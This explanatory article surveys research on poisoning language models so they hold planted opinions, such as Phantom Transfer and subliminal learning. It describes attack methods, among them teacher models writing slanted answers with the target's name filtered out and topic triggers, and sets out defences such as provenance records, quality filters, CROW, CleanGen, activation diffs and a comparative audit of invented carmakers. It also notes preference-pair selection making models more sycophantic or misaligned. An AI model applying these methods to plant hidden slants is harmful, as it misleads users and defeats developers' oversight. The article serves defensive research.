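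The gaps for Catholicism are harder to interpret than those for Stalin. Catholicism is a branch of Christianity, so a model that answers "Christianity" may just be less specific, whereas one that answers "Lenin" has named a different person. The small gaps for Reagan and the United Kingdom don't prove that those attacks were precise, since neither count would include a new preference for Abraham Lincoln or Australia. Each answer also names only one favourite, so a model could become equally positive about Stalin and Lenin and still name just one of them. Contrast prompts about each leader would avoid this problem.

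Even so, the result differs sharply from that of Yan and colleagues, whose poisoned answers named Biden and barely affected sentiment toward Harris. Phantom Transfer removes the target's name and leaves only the traces of admiration in the teacher's word choice. Much of that wording would suit Lenin as well as Stalin, so the student has little to tell them apart.

Subjects related to a trigger can also set off the behaviour. In another version of the attack, Gemma 3 reworded the prompts as an admirer of Reagan and answered them as an admirer of Catholicism, and the researchers again filtered out clear references to either. Student models trained on this data named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States raised the rate by a smaller amount, and mentioning robotics or jazz had even less effect. The attack worked much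 worse with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target.

### Hidden traces or shared meaning?

There are two broad explanations for how text can pass on a preference without mentioning its object. The link between the text and the object may exist only inside one model, as when a quirk of its weights connects cats with certain digits. Or it may exist in human writing, where any model can learn it. For example, British schools teach the equation of a straight line as y = mx + c, while American schools usually teach y = mx + b, and the British version appeared in the pro-UK data. A student model that sees thousands of such details could become more favorable to Britain without reading its name.

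Draganov and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, though they consider the question open. The strongest evidence for it is the transfer between model families, especially since Qwen3 acquired the preference for Reagan much more strongly than the teacher's own relative did. The greater effect of open questions and the near misses also support it. Training on talk of iron will and discipline could easily lead a model to Lenin, but there is no particular reason a quirk in a model's weights would. The preference also survived when a different model reworded every answer, which should remove most traces of the first model's habits.

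A theoretical account makes this kind of transfer less mysterious. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the observation that language models have a roughly linear structure. In simplified form, the log-probability of an answer y to prompt x under a standing instruction s is close to a product of two vectors:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx u(s) \cdot v(x, y)$$

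An instruction to love Catholicism changes u(s), which makes every answer whose v points even slightly in the direction of that change more likely, including answers about camping. A single answer reveals almost nothing about the instruction, but the small effects of thousands of answers add up to nearly the effect of the instruction itself. If different models have similar v's, the effect will transfer between them.

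Aden-Ali and colleagues used this to plant traits by selection alone. They score each pair in an existing preference dataset by how much the instruction widens the gap between the two answers:

$$w = \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_- \mid x, s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi(y_- \mid x)}$$

Training on the high-scoring pairs then pushes a model toward the instructed behavior, without anyone writing a new answer or changing a label. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to a public preference dataset. DPO on the selected pairs made every student model more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on randomly selected pairs did, and the effect carried over to models other than the one that scored the pairs. The scoring model hadn't written the text, so its writing habits can't have carried the trait. However, these traits were general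 dispositions, and it remains to be shown whether selection can improve a model's opinion of one company.

The steering-vector account fits Phantom Transfer less well. Draganov and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B write answers under a steering vector for each target instead of an instruction, and they removed none of the answers. The effect on the text was obvious. When asked why someone might visit a zoo, the steered model praised "the intricate beauty of God's creation". Yet students trained on such text rarely scored above 20% on the wide count, and never above 26%, which the researchers call confusing. Part of the reason may be that the steered sets had 10,000 answers, compared with up to 52,000 in the main attack, but a set of 5,000 answers to open questions had produced higher scores.

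This result counts against one way of making the data, but it doesn't show that the students in the main attack learned something other than a steering vector. Blank and colleagues say that a vector can have both effects that many models share and effects peculiar to one. Only the peculiar effects survive the filter in lists of numbers, but some of the shared ones could also survive it in prose. On this view, subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer have the same mechanism and differ in which effects the text can carry.

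Some evidence suggests that hidden traces play a part. The next table averages the narrow count over Catholicism, Reagan and the United Kingdom. It leaves out Stalin because GPT-4.1's data for him didn't work.

| Student | Gemma 3 12B as teacher | GPT-4.1 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 18% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 42% | 45% |

GPT-4.1 learned more from its own answers than from Gemma's, and Gemma learned far more from its own than from GPT-4.1's. OLMo, which is related to neither, learned about equally from both. These results would fit if each teacher's text carried one signal that other models can learn and another that only the teacher's own model can. They are only weak evidence for this, because there were two teachers and one training run for each pairing of teacher and student.

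Mixing the two teachers' data also hinted that they don't share a signal. GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan 22% of the time when half its training answers came from each teacher, compared with 76% when they all came from Gemma and 42% when they all came from GPT-4.1. A shared signal should have produced a rate between those two. However, the mixed set kept only prompts for which both teachers' answers had passed the filters, so it was probably smaller.

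The results for narrow questions are the hardest to interpret. Poisoning worked better when a set of poisoned answers to open questions was combined with poisoned answers to narrow questions than when it was combined with clean answers. The poisoned narrow answers may carry some signal, but it could hardly lie in their meaning, since "Madrid" means the same thing from an admirer of Catholicism as from anyone else. Alternatively, the clean answers may have weakened the poisoning. If some of them answered open questions, they would have trained the student back toward its usual tone, while answers like "Madrid" would not have changed its tone. Comparing clean and poisoned answers to the same narrow questions would show which explanation is right.

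A developer worried about hidden traces in training data could refuse to train a model on text generated by related models. That rule would have prevented the transfer of the preference for cats, but it would not have protected Qwen3, which picked up its favorable view of Reagan from a Google model's text.

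## Finding and removing planted sentiment

A training answer that calls the Norvik comfortable, safe and good value could come from an attacker or from an honest annotator who likes the car. The text is the same in both cases, so no filter can distinguish them from that answer alone. Evidence of an attack has to come from many answers taken together or from a comparison with a clean model.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Assume that honest annotators favour a typical carmaker in 60% of their answers and that an attacker favours Norvik in all of them. If one contributor supplies n answers about Norvik and all of them are favourable, that result is likelier from an attacker than from an honest annotator by a factor of

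$$\left(\frac{1}{0.6}\right)^{n}$$

One answer gives a factor of 1.7, which is almost no evidence, while 20 answers give a factor of about 27,000. But the calculation assumes that honest answers are independent, and they won't be if the Norvik is an excellent car. So the developer also needs to know how other contributors and a clean model describe it.

### When one example is enough

Filters that check one example at a time have sometimes caught poison. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on poisoned datasets from earlier work. A judge model first read 1,000 samples to look for suspicious themes, then removed every example that contained a nonsense code word. It also removed every example from a set of seemingly harmless facts that gives a model Hitler's persona, but in that test the researchers had told it how the attack worked.

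Planted sentiment can look odd in a single example too. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider their poisoned pairs hard to detect because the poisoned answers closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning. That resemblance would defeat a filter that looks for unusual text. But an answer about wrinkles that mentions Coca-Cola is strange, and a judge model told to look for irrelevant brand names would probably catch many such answers.

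Single examples can therefore reveal an attack if they contain something odd or if the developer knows what to filter for. A developer who knew the target was Norvik could delete every answer about it and lose almost nothing, without having to sort honest praise from planted praise. Fluent, mildly slanted answers about a subject that nobody suspects are difficult to detect.

### Records and filters

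The earliest defence is to record where the data came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the web address and collection time of each item, which model wrote each synthetic example, and a log of every later change. They also suggest periodically planting known bad examples to check that nobody has tampered with the filters.

Such records let a developer group the answers about Norvik by contributor and compare the groups, though the records don't reveal a slant on their own. If a problem turns up later, the developer can remove one source and retrain. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works against planted opinions, and an attacker who contributes under several names would make the comparison much less useful.

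The next step is to filter the data. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every example in their poisoned Alpaca sets, and they dropped those that scored below a cut-off. They reasoned that a poisoned answer should fit its question less well, because the attacker has removed the instruction that produced it.

The filter kept about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, including roughly 18% of the clean ones. The table shows how many of the 520 poisoned examples remained, calculated from the poison rates after filtering. The quality column shows how GPT-4 rated text-davinci-003's slanted answers to the test questions, out of 10. Text-davinci-003 also wrote the poisoned answers under the same instruction, so these ratings are a fair guide to their quality.

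| Attack | Quality of slanted answers | Poisoned examples kept | Share of poison kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of OpenAI | 4.7 | 3 | 1% |
| Criticism of Biden | 5.7 | 14 | 3% |
| Praise of OpenAI | 6.0 | 12 | 2% |
| Criticism of abortion | 6.7 | 64 | 12% |
| Praise of abortion | 6.9 | 83 | 16% |
| Praise of Biden | 7.2 | 106 | 20% |

In general, the better the slanted answers were, the more of them survived the filter. For praise of Biden, filtering raised the poison rate from 1% to 1.14%, which is slightly worse than removing examples at random. The filter removes bad answers, so it catches a slant only if the slant makes the answer worse.

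Models trained on the filtered data show the same split. In the first three attacks in the table, the effect fell to about the level of a clean model. In the other three, it weakened but didn't disappear. This is unsurprising, given that 52 poisoned examples had been enough to make about 40% of answers about Biden negative.

The filter also discarded more than 42,000 clean examples. That may not matter much for Alpaca, since a small set of good examples can train a model well, but it would be a serious loss for a dataset that was good to begin with.

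Yan and colleagues mention a more drastic option, which is to keep the prompts and have another model write new answers to all of them. They didn't test it because it might change the quality of the data too much. It should work well against a topic trigger, where the slant is entirely in the answers, as long as the new model has no slant of its own. Adding normal answers about the target also weakens the attack, but no developer can do that for every controversial subject.

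### Separate sources for SFT and the reward model

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the SFT data and the reward model's training data from different sources, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model. Best-of-N amplifies little praise when the reward model is clean, although they tested this only by re-ranking existing answers.

This defence requires few resources, but it fails if the attacker has poisoned both sources. It also doesn't help a developer who uses only SFT and DPO, because both train the language model directly on the poisoned answers. A developer with two sources could also train a reward model on each. If one scores praise of Norvik much higher than the other does, the data behind both is worth inspecting.

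### After training

The simplest remedy for a model that is already poisoned is to ask for an accurate, unbiased answer in every prompt. Yan and colleagues found that this had almost no effect on the poisoned Alpaca models. When they poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the request cut the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. The share for a clean model was 0.5%, so the request removed about 60% of the increase caused by poisoning.

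Alpaca was bad at following instructions in general, which probably explains much of the difference. A current model might do better than GPT-3.5. But a poisoned model also has to detect its own biased statements, and the poisoned examples have trained it to treat them as normal answers.

Das and colleagues tested two tools that don't require the developer to know the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, because they tend to change smoothly on clean inputs and more erratically on triggered ones. CleanGen leaves the model unchanged and runs a trusted model beside it. When the suspect model assigns a word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces that word with the trusted model's prediction.

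The table shows results for attacks meant to make the model criticize a target, averaged over three targets and four poison rates. The clean model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Attack | Negativity: before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU: before | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
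| SFT on Llama 2's own answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Das and colleagues conclude that both tools mitigate the attacks, but this overstates how well CROW worked. It failed against virtual prompt injection, the strongest attack, and made the model less capable. At the highest poison rate, negativity rose from 0.39 to 0.46. CROW did remove the slant that SFT had planted with Llama 2's own answers, but it again made the model less capable, lowering its MMLU score to 0.32, when guessing earns about 0.25. Both attacks used a topic trigger, so the type of trigger can't explain why CROW failed against only one of them. The obvious difference is that GPT-4 wrote the answers for virtual prompt injection, but it isn't clear why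 this should affect CROW.

CleanGen reduced the effect of every attack to about the level of a clean model, with no loss of ability. Das and colleagues stress that it needs more computing resources, because two models have to be in memory at once. A bigger problem is that their trusted model was the clean Llama 2 from which they had made the poisoned models. A developer with a clean model that good could release it instead. In practice the trusted model would probably be older or weaker, and CleanGen might then overwrite what the new model had legitimately learned.

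Both tools are hard to judge on praise because most of the attacks that aimed for it had barely changed the scores in the first place. CROW sometimes pushed answers in the wrong direction. It moved models trained with DPO to praise a target from 0.15 to 0.19, which made them more negative than the clean model.

### Asking the model

None of the data filters that Draganov and colleagues tried reliably stopped poison that never names its target. A tester can still question the finished model. In the same study, a judge model read answers to direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and reported whether something seemed off. It flagged the poisoned models in 100% of tests, but also flagged a clean model in 30%.

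That false alarm rate is too high for routine use. If 1 model in 100 contains poison, testing 100 models would produce one correct alarm and about 30 false ones. The other audits did no better. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones. Draganov and colleagues got mixed results when they began a sentence, such as a declaration of loyalty, and had the model complete it.

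Direct questions and sentence completion both worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. A topic trigger should be easier to find than a code word, because a tester can set it off by asking about the subject. But the tester still has to think of that subject and then decide whether the answer is biased. Banerjee and Aarne point out that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Comparing the model with another one avoids some of that disagreement, since the tester only has to show that something changed.

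### Comparing activations

A developer who has kept the model from before fine-tuning can look for the change inside it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of random web text. They then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few words:

$$\bar{\delta} = \text{average of } \big[h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

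The researchers translated this difference into related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which exaggerated whatever training had changed. An AI agent received the results, tried five prompts on the two models and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the broad aim for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even though it could try 50 prompts.

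Training on lists of numbers had given one of the 33 models a strongly positive sentiment toward cats. The agent discovered this from the activation results without trying any prompts. This is encouraging because a filter would have found no mention of cats in the training data. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing activations as a defence against their attack, but they didn't test it.

The method looks much less promising for a small amount of poison in a large dataset. Minder and colleagues think the traces appear because all the fine-tuning examples share a theme, so the model can lower its loss by keeping that theme active constantly. When they mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. In Yan and colleagues' main experiment, other data outnumbered the poison by 99 to 1. Random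 web text also seldom mentions the target, so it may not bring out a slant that is triggered by a topic. Running both models on questions about many companies would be a better test.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews a monitor that flags prompts whose activations line up unusually well with the changes from fine-tuning. At best, the monitor stopped 100% of requests containing a trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. The paper also warns that the published results of such methods can't be compared with one another.

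*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for tasks on which the fine-tuned model's next-word predictions differ most from the original model's, then searches sample answers for words typical of only one of the two. It doesn't need activations, and it can find poison that has no explicit trigger if the poisoned task is on the auditor's list. But harmless fine-tuning also introduces new words, and the method can't always tell these from planted ones.

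Any fine-tuning changes a model, so the original model is an imperfect standard of comparison. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with hidden tool use, instead compared each poisoned model with a control trained by the same recipe without the poison. The activations separated the two clearly at 8 billion parameters but only barely at 4 billion. An outside auditor would need the training recipe and clean data to build such a control.

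### An audit of 20 carmakers

An auditor can make a similar comparison using only the models' answers. The auditor doesn't need to know the target to follow the procedure below, but the target has to be among the subjects tested. The carmaker numbers are invented.

1. Choose 20 carmakers and write 200 questions that would suit any of them.
2. Put every question to a clean model and to the suspect model, changing only the carmaker's name.
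3. Have a judge model decide whether each answer is positive about the carmaker.
4. Calculate how much the share of positive answers changed for each carmaker, then subtract the median change for all 20.

Subtracting the median matters because the suspect model may simply be more cheerful about everything. Here the median change is +3 points.

| Carmaker | Clean model | Suspect model | Change | Change minus median |
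|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik | 54% | 74% | +20 | +17 |
| Halden | 66% | 67% | +1 | −2 |
| Kestrin | 31% | 33% | +2 | −1 |
| Aldane | 69% | 53% | −16 | −19 |
| Other 16, on average | 65% | 68% | +3 | 0 |

Kestrin once cheated on emissions tests, and both models learned about it in pretraining. An auditor who looked only at the suspect model would probably conclude that someone had poisoned it against Kestrin, and would miss Norvik, which would look like a fairly popular company. Yan and colleagues' results include a real case where an auditor could make the same kind of mistake. Their unpoisoned model was negative about Anthropic in 14.4% of its answers, compared with 1.0% to 6.2% for nine other organisations.

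Comparing the two models clears Kestrin, but chance can still cause false alarms. If the answers are independent, a cut-off of 10 points with 200 questions per carmaker would flag about 1 in 30 carmakers that nobody had targeted, and a cut-off of 15 points would flag about 1 in 600. At the 15-point cut-off, an audit of 1,000 subjects would produce about two false alarms, and a fresh set of questions should clear both. The audit would take 400,000 answers across the two models, which a large developer could afford.

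Suppose the carmaker Aldane recalled a million cars last year, and the suspect model's training data includes the news but the clean model's data predates it. The suspect model's answers about Aldane would be more negative for a good reason, and the company would still look targeted if the auditor asked new questions. The auditor would have to read the answers to see whether they keep mentioning the recall. Using a clean model trained on equally recent data would avoid this false alarm.

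For Norvik, the auditor would check the records of where the data came from. If 52 of the 60 training answers about the company came from one contributor, the developer could retrain without that contributor's data and repeat the audit. If Norvik's score fell back to about 57%, those answers caused the change. The result wouldn't show whether the contributor was a paid attacker or an enthusiastic Norvik owner.
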